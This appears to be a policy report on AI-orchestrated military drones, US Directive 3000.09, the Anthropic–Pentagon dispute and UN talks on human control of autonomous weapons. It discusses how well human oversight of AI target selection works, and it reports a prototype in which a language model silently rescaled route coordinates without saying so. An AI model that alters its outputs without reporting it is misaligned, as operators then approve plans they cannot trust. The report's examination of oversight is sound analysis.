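The word "threat" is ambiguous. The lieutenant may mean an armed speedboat, while the software may include any vessel that ignores a radio call, such as a fishing boat whose skipper is asleep. A human crew could ask what the lieutenant meant, or would know from the morning's briefing. Some defence officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon should use generative AI only to translate commands, not to control the drones. Even under that restriction, a model that translates "threat" into a list of vessel types would help determine what the drones treat as hostile.

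The sentence also sets no limit on what the vehicles may do once a threat crosses the line and they stop waiting. They could alert the lieutenant, follow the boat, block its way or attack it. An experienced crew would fall back on their standing rules about the use of force. Software can follow those rules only if somebody has entered them. Otherwise, the planner has to use a default that the lieutenant may never have seen.

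A large plan also takes time to check. If each of the twelve vehicles gets five tasks, the lieutenant has sixty to check, which takes five minutes at five seconds each. She has time for that at the start of a quiet watch. But when a speedboat appears and the software draws up a new plan, the boat, at 40 knots, covers about six kilometres while she reads it. A summary would be quicker to read, but she would then be approving the plan based on the software's own description of it.

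The Pentagon's guidance requires the orchestrator to keep working when the connection is intermittent and to show operators how much communication they really have, "preventing false assumptions of control". This matters a great deal for an order with "unless" in it. If jamming cuts the link after the lieutenant approves the plan, the boats will keep following her order. If a fishing boat arrives an hour later, they will respond in whatever way she and the software had settled on before it appeared.

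### Language commands in simulation

Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured some of these errors. Neither was a weapon trial or involved real drones or human operators.

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested the first two steps. They synthesised spoken commands in 14 voices with 11 accents and ran each with and without background noise. A speech recogniser transcribed the commands, and a small language model converted each into one of 13 permitted actions and the name of a drone or team.

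The recogniser often confused words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too" or "red" and "read". It once heard "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person". The researchers therefore told the language model to correct likely mishearings. Over 10,000 runs this improved the results considerably:

| Audio | Correction | Right action | Right drone or team | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% |
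| Clean | Yes | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Noisy | No | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Noisy | Yes | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |

Even with correction and clean audio, the software got almost three in ten commands at least partly wrong. It was worse at identifying which vehicles should act than what they should do. This is a particular problem for a mixed fleet, because the right order sent to the wrong vehicle may be dangerous.

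Ameri and colleagues also measured how often the software wrongly carried out a critical command, such as landing or aborting the mission. With correction, this rate was 7.4 per cent in clean audio and 15.3 per cent in noise. Their design requires the operator to confirm critical commands, which should catch many such errors, but the experiment did not include an operator.

Even when it recognized the words correctly, the software had trouble distinguishing "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, from "suspend", which makes it hover in place. A phrase like "stop what you are doing" could mean either. Confusing the two could leave an armed drone hovering over a crowd when the operator wanted it to leave.

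These figures probably overstate the errors a good military system would make. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, and the researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of some commands. A larger language model might also do better. But a frightened soldier shouting over an engine may be harder to understand than a synthesiser reading a prepared sentence.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) handled the later steps, turning a typed request into a search plan. One request was to check some houses because one might be on fire. A language model using a satellite map chose up to 15 places to inspect, and ordinary route-planning software divided them among one to five simulated drones. Another model examined the camera pictures and reported those that seemed to show the incident.

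The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions (96 per cent). In five of the eleven failures, the planner had put no inspection point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. Sautenkov and colleagues intend the operator to check the points before launch, but a missing point is much harder to notice than a misplaced one.

The operator typed one sentence instead of plotting routes, but much of the effort saved then went into checking pictures, even when the mission succeeded. The median mission returned 37 pictures, and in the typical wildfire mission 43 per cent of them did not show the fire. At ten seconds each, 37 pictures take just over six minutes to check, about as long as the flight.

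An earlier prototype let the language model write its own code for the routes. One model changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The researchers then moved the geometry into fixed code that the model could call but not rewrite. They also made the software discard answers that placed several buildings at equal intervals along a straight line, because the model had probably invented them. Engineers can block errors like these once they know about them, which is better than hoping an operator will spot them on a map.

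### Atlas and the British trial

China has shown a much larger fleet than either experiment used. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV presented Atlas, a system with a launch vehicle that carries 48 fixed-wing drones and a command vehicle that can reportedly control 96. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) says that one operator can manage all 96 and that the launcher releases a drone every three seconds. Two launchers could therefore put 96 drones in the air in under two and a half minutes, which would give an operator a second and a half per drone to choose targets as they launched.

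CCTV showed a test with three similar-looking targets on a range. Atlas reportedly identified the command vehicle among them by itself and sent drones to attack it. Software that picked at random would have succeeded one time in three, so a single success is little evidence of how well Atlas recognises targets. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the operator had to approve the choice before the attack.

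SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that all the claims come from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts. The launcher carries the logo of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that one of the company's research institutes later wrote that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective" and warned against judging swarms by the spectacle of hundreds of drones flying together.

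It was similarly unclear whether a human or a drone chose the targets in Auterion's strike on inflatable tanks in Florida. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

The British Army's trial was far more modest. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, reports eight weeks of experiments with eight drones under collective control. The Army tested two systems, one from BlueBear, owned by the Swedish company Saab, and one from a group led by Applied Intuition, which OpenAI supported in the American contest. Dstl says the systems are intended for forward tasks such as reconnaissance.

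This evidence also comes from the people responsible for the project, and Dstl calls the trial a success without publishing completion rates, workload or errors. But soldiers used the equipment in the field for weeks, so the Army learned more about daily use than it would have from a staged attack. The trial makes it credible that a small team of drones can work under collective control, but it does not support claims about 96 drones.

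### An operator at the centre

Strasiser said in the November announcement that AVO "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG when the contest opened, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why.

In another Pentagon contest, the Defense Innovation Unit invited bids, due by 29 November 2026, for armed robot boats to shoot down drones and helicopters. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems* lists compatibility with AVO among the main attributes sought, along with human-in-the-loop controls for arming, firing and aborting. If those controls work as described, a lieutenant who approved a plan too quickly would still have a separate decision to make before a boat fired. Whether AVO itself counts as part of a weapon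 depends on Directive 3000.09.

Critics worry that the operator will mostly approve plans made by software. Defense One calls human-in-the-loop oversight of thousands of systems at once a "mathematical impossibility". That is true of judging thousands of attacks, but it is too broad a claim about orchestration, because most tasks in a plan are more like OFFSET's searches, which one order can safely cover. The risk arises when a plan also contains attacks and the operator approves them in the same way.

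The announced tests may not reveal when an operator approves plans without reading them. An operator who does this has a very light workload, so an orchestrator could score well on workload while making supervision worse. The OFFSET workload study had the same limitation.

A more informative test would put deliberate errors into some plans, such as an unwatched stretch of Line Bravo or a fishing boat labelled as a threat, and count how many errors the operators caught before approving the plans. Sautenkov and colleagues plan to measure error detection in a study with real users. The Pentagon has not said whether its evaluators measured it.

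## US Directive 3000.09 and the standard of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 determines which approvals a weapon with autonomous functions, including a robot boat controlled by an orchestrator, needs before American forces can use it. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It binds the whole department, but the department can rewrite it, and in June 2026 the president ordered it to do so.

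### No ban, and no rule that a human must be in the loop

Even some people in the military misunderstand the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. The Congressional Research Service also corrects news reports that American policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

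The directive requires semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper calls the word flexible because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

Judgment is a looser requirement than control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with care and within the law of war, but they don't have to steer it or approve each attack. A commander who knows how a drone's software performs could meet the standard by sending it to search an empty forest for an hour, even if nobody can contact it afterwards, but might not meet it by sending the same drone over a town. This flexibility lets a single policy cover both a warship's gun and a quadcopter,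 but makes it hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken the policy.

The 2023 revision kept the standard. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Kahn (2023, *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*), his co-author on the nine-country experiment on automation bias, also thought the revision clarified the policy more than it changed it.

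### Tests, time and area

The vague standard comes with more concrete requirements. According to the Department of Defense, developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. Developers must also retest the weapon after a software change to check that critical safety features still work. This retesting would make it hard for an American unit to match the weekly software updates that Russia reportedly makes to the V2U.

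A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input before continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition limited only the time, and the 2023 edition added the area and other conditions. For example, a drone blown outside its assigned area must turn back, stop or request instructions. If it has lost its link, it can only turn back or stop. Neither edition sets a maximum time or area, so a commander can choose generous limits.

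The directive also does not specify how much risk is tolerable. Developers must minimise failures that lead to unintended attacks, but the glossary defines this as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Minimising therefore cannot mean reducing the risk as far as possible, because that would require a weapon that never attacked anything.

### Two reviews by senior officials

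Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

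Before development, the officials mostly examine a design and plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the way the weapon chooses targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need test results that assess how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, and the developers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

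Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend drones and robot boats in the same way, an exemption the Pentagon added in 2023;
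- weapons that use non-lethal means such as electronic jamming against equipment.

These weapons still have to pass the tests and meet the standard of human judgment. But the exemption for defending bases would probably cover a new system like Patriot, even though the crews supervising Patriot in 2003 failed to stop that year's shootdowns. The exemption makes sense for speed, since a base under missile attack needs an automatic defence, but it is harder to justify as a judgment about which weapons are safe.

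The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". In the 2012 edition, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. So a waiver probably removes the senior officials' check that the legal review was done, but not the legal review itself.

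According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. If the Pentagon changes the directive, it must also explain the change to the defence committees within 30 days.

Human Rights Watch knew of no weapon that had gone through the directive's senior review by 2019, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was unwilling to discuss these reviews. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

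### Two drones under the directive

Under Directive 3000.09, an FPV drone with terminal guidance, like the ones Ukrainian pilots use, is semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target. The US Army could buy one without senior review, but it would have to record why the drone is exempt.

The Army would still have to test the drone against jamming and find out what it does when it loses sight of its target. The developers must also make any "unintended engagement", such as the tracker jumping from a truck to a bus, acceptably rare. But the directive does not limit the time between lock and impact, so it would permit even the 100 seconds of unsupervised flight that one Ukrainian module allows, if this fitted the commander's intentions.

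Under the 2012 edition, an armed semi-autonomous drone that lost its link could not go on to attack targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 edition drops this rule, but that probably doesn't loosen the policy much. A drone meant to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior reviews. A drone that broke the rule would also have needed senior approval under the 2012 edition.

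Suppose the Army wants the hypothetical loitering munition that searches a wooded square, ten kilometres on a side, for an anti-aircraft launcher. Naming a type of target does not count as selecting one, so this drone is an autonomous weapon and needs both reviews. An abort button would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised lethal weapons cover only defence, and this drone is used to attack.

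The reviewers would have to consider the civilian trucks in the square. With 200 trucks and software that mistakes one in a hundred for the launcher, the drone hits a civilian truck in about 63 per cent of missions. Reducing that to 5 per cent would require software that mistakes no more than about one truck in 2,300. The directive does not specify whether 5 per cent is low enough. The reviewers could also approve the drone only for smaller areas, or for places with no civilian traffic.

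The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which are part of the directive, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A drone with no radio could be stopped only if it detected its own mistake, which is difficult when a truck looks like a launcher.

| Weapon | How the directive probably treats it | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot steers to impact, by radio or cable | Outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | None |
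| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Automatic gun defending a crewed ship, with a supervisor | Autonomous, but exempt | None |
| Drone hunting launchers in an area, with an abort button | Autonomous | Two |
| The same drone without a link | Autonomous | Two |

A drone that could choose targets by itself is also exempt if the Army intends to use it only against targets an operator has selected. Commanders may not use or modify it in any other way without approval, and a software update that makes a semi-autonomous drone autonomous triggers the senior reviews. But the unit may already have the hardware to select targets autonomously, so in an emergency this safeguard depends on people following the rules.

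### Too few people to apply the rules

The directive relies on a separate plan for responsible AI, and the Pentagon is well behind on it. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in October 2026 that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division that runs the plan had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

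GAO also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and those from four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. An autonomous weapon cannot pass the review before fielding without a monitoring plan, so any weapon project among the three would have had more work to do before it could pass.

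### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg obtained it and described it in June in an article republished by NDTV. A new chapter describes a future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them. It also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

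The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came out of a multi-year process and included more attention to preventing civilian harm. The new chapter exempts no weapon from Directive 3000.09, but it shows what kinds of weapons the reviewers may have to consider.

On 5 June President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year thereafter. The new version must speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers", while keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. The memorandum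 doesn't mention the standard of human judgment, so the Pentagon could keep, tighten or drop that standard.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a new directive, and there was no public report that it had issued one. The 2023 edition remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have issued a replacement without publishing it, in which case the law would require it to tell the defence committees but not the public. But both earlier editions were public, so a delay seems more likely.

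### Friendly fire and the bills in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions about the update. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he warns that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. He asked for answers by 26 June on:

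1. how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on a recommendation from AI;
2. whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries want to use such incidents to cost the United States its access to bases and airspace;
3. how it was balancing speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates a weapon into causing an accident;
4. what protects civilians in host countries;
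5. whether allies know about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory;
6. who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and whether DAWG, the Pentagon's drone warfare group, has its own staff for this.

Gallego is concerned about manipulation as well as malfunctions. An enemy who learned what a drone's software mistakes for a launcher could put such an object next to an allied barracks and draw an attack without breaking into the software. The attack might also turn the host country against the Americans. The directive requires testing against an enemy who adapts, and its definition of failure includes decoys and false signals, but shorter tests would leave less time to find such tricks.

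The question about friendly fire also covers weapons that the senior reviews do not. In 2003 a Patriot battery, a supervised defensive weapon, shot down an allied British aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, the host country. Changing only the senior reviews would do little to prevent a similar accident.

Some members of Congress want to put parts of the directive into law so that the Pentagon could not remove them on its own. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of an autonomous weapon as the directive.

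The Senate Armed Services Committee included similar rules in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests.

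NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. Writing the phrase into law would make it permanent without making it clearer. The incident reports could be more useful, since they would show Congress how often the weapons go wrong. The committee's draft isn't the final bill, and in October the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final version as undecided.

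### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fell out over who sets the limits on military use of the company's technology. According to the Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

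Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic and the Pentagon differ on weapons because the directive does not ban fully autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out in a paper on the dispute that the directive's requirement of human judgment does not mean a human must be in the loop. A contract that allowed every lawful use would let the Pentagon put Claude in a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the reviews. Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the Pentagon's own policy, and one that the Pentagon could not change by revising a directive.

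The argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments and their officials answer for the use of force, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. This argument is weaker if the terms are clear before the Pentagon signs. The argument for Anthropic's position is that a company can reasonably refuse to sell its product for a use it objects to, and the government can buy from another supplier. This is less persuasive if no other supplier has a comparable product.

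The June memorandum tends to favour the Pentagon. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. This requirement clearly covers a company that switches off its software during an operation, but it is less clear whether it covers a restriction that both sides agreed to at the start.

### Whether orchestration software is a weapon

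The Pentagon could also use the revision to settle how the directive applies to software such as the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO), which assigns tasks to drones and boats but carries no warhead. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a manufacturer could argue that its orchestrator needs no review.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by defining autonomous weapons to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is part of a munition or is software that commands one. The existing test already depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of, and CSIS expects orchestration software to choose targets soon. A review of only the drones would then miss the software that makes the decision to kill.

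The hypothetical lieutenant guarding a harbour shows how this could happen. Suppose each of her robot boats fires only at vessels that somebody has designated. Reviewers looking at the boat alone would classify it as semi-autonomous. If the Navy then connects it to an orchestrator that identifies threats and designates them as targets, a person no longer selects the targets, even though the boat itself hasn't changed.

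The current directive arguably covers this case. Its glossary defines an operator as a person, so a designation by software doesn't count as an operator's selection, and the boat and orchestrator together form an autonomous weapon. But this depends on somebody reviewing the two together, which is easy to overlook when different companies make them. CSIS's definition would make the duty to review them together explicit.

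Just Security considers the existing categories sound and proposes a narrower update, in which the Pentagon would explain how they apply to difficult cases. One is a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, making it unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers each tank. Another is AI that plans operations and recommends actions to a commander. Just Security and CSIS agree about much of the problem, and both expect autonomy to move from single weapons into networks, but they disagree about whether solving it requires a new definition.

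CSIS weakens its case by adding that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, that might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for drones. Three senior officials could not review every such program and every major update. The proposed definition itself is more manageable because it covers only software that both selects and engages targets. CSIS also wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomous systems in exercises now, so it does not intend the definition to slow the move to autonomy.

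Even that definition leaves out software that only recommends targets, although a hurried operator may accept whatever it recommends. A House subcommittee has proposed language covering such software, including programs that develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Separate rules seem sensible, because a program that advises people needs different tests from one that acts without them. Whichever definition the Pentagon adopts, it will still have to decide what should happen when targets scatter.

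For AVO, the classification should depend on what the lieutenant approves. If she approves each attack on a vessel she has looked at, the boats are semi-autonomous and the orchestrator is a planning tool. If she approves only an order to stop any "threat" that crosses a line, and the software classifies a fishing boat as a threat and sends an armed boat to attack it, the software has selected the target.

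## The United Nations talks on how much human control to require

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American armed forces. Governments discuss international rules at United Nations talks in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through attached agreements called protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

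### Twelve years of talks and a deadline of 2028

The members began informal meetings in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts had to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft, known as the rolling text, during thirty days of meetings spread over three years.

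In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later 76 countries supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members. On the last evening, Friday 4 September 2026, the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially doing so. The group adopted its report early on Saturday.

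The conference that could act on the report opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Campaigners wanted a binding protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On 21 November, the members settled for something weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. An expert group will draft the accord and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

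Diplomats and journalists disagree about how significant this decision is. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) describes it as opening formal negotiations, while the Los Angeles Times calls it an extension of discussions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the way to a binding agreement was "still open". The experts must now produce an instrument, which they did not have to do before. But the consensus rule still applies, so in 2028 any member can block the text or prevent it from being binding.

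Governments that want a treaty could instead go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. A treaty made this way would bind only the countries that joined it. Countries negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW after its members failed to agree on one, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

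### What the main governments want

The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. It proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control", arguing that the existing laws of war do not require such control, and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This fits the Pentagon's directive, which also calls for judgment.

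Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. That approach would let Russia count setting a weapon's parameters before launch as control.

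China's position is harder to classify. At the same meeting it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a next step that all members could accept. In a 2018 working paper it had described the weapons that concerned it as having five features, including being impossible to stop and learning beyond human expectations. A Russian V2U without a modem is impossible to stop but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't learn in that way, so it would probably fall outside China's description. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that China's approach keeps "a rhetorical commitment to human control" and leaves ample room for interpretation.

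LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country has tested a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link. Such testing is compatible with support for a protocol if the protocol would limit these drones rather than ban them all.

Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, accepted the September report only on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations. Israel joined Russia and the United States in resisting a binding outcome in November, according to ABC Color.

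The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning those that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but, unlike a tank, it may be back to carrying ordinary passengers by the time a drone reaches it. The draft report of July 2026 contained neither the ban nor the restriction.

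### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent through Article 36, a British campaign group, which used it in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The group started from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and also for a person to press a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out the second case.

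People have defined "meaningful human control" differently. Horowitz and Scharre suggested three parts in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015): the operator makes an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, has enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and uses a weapon that engineers have tested and that the operator has learned to control. They warned against holding autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than older ones, since bomber crews in the Second World War often had little idea what their bombs would hit.

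*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that concern more than the operator. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, such as the presence of a child. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it. A drone with an abort button could still fail the first condition if neither the software nor the operator notices the child.

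By December 2025 the diplomats' draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the final session the chair proposed "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. Israel's delegate argued that the old order suggested ongoing human control over the weapon, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human, but Britain supported the change because some controls are not human. A program that keeps a drone inside an area on a map would be one example.

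Singapore objected to another proposal, apparently Ireland's, that would require people to be able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was operating. Its delegate pointed out that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The Red Cross took a middle position, saying that the law requires control over the weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon.

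For a drone that searches for vehicles after losing its link, these wordings would probably lead to different results:

| Wording | Who favoured it | A drone with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act on human judgment throughout | Apparently Ireland | Not allowed |
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many treaty supporters | Disputed |
| Human control over effects | Red Cross | Allowed within tight limits, never against people |
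| Control and human judgment | Israel and Britain, among others | Allowed if judgment before launch is enough |
| Good faith human judgement and care | United States | Allowed |

### Three duties, and what a commander can settle before launch

All these wordings are meant to help armed forces obey the laws of war, which already apply to every weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out three duties. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but most governments regard the core of these duties as binding on everyone.

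- **Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.
- **Precaution** means doing everything feasible to check the target and to reduce harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

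Suppose a commander sends a drone without a link to find and destroy an anti-aircraft launcher. She can do part of the work for each duty in advance:

| Duty | What she can do before launch | What she cannot know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Choose an area where few civilian vehicles look like a launcher | Whether the drone has found the launcher, and whether its crew is surrendering |
| Proportionality | Compare the usual number of civilians nearby with the value of the launcher | Who will be beside it on impact |
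| Precaution | Test the software, choose a quiet hour and a small charge, set a time limit | Whether something will happen that would make a person stop |

Proportionality depends on what an attacker expects and does not require perfect prediction, so it seems the easiest requirement to settle early. But an estimate made before launch averages over situations that a person watching the target could tell apart. Suppose that 98 of every 100 attacks on missile launchers harm no civilians, and in the other two a bus pulls up beside the launcher and all 20 passengers die. That is 40 deaths in 100 attacks, or 0.4 per attack. A commander might reasonably accept 0.4 expected deaths to destroy a launcher that threatens her side's aircraft, but an operator who could see the bus would wait for it to leave.

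The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to apply. If nobody can see the drone's video, it cannot become apparent to the crew that the attack should stop. That may excuse them, as it excuses an artillery crew whose shell is already in the air, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while a V2U can search for an hour. The same rules require all feasible precautions. A unit that chose a drone nobody could stop, when it could have used one on a fibre-optic cable, would find its choice harder to defend than a unit that had no other way through the jamming.

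Recognising surrender is a problem of distinction that planning cannot solve. The Red Cross finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful killings, because people surrender and get wounded. That is the best argument for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it would hold even if the software never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

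### What the draft would require

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, turns these duties into practical measures. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It prohibits using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States should also:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
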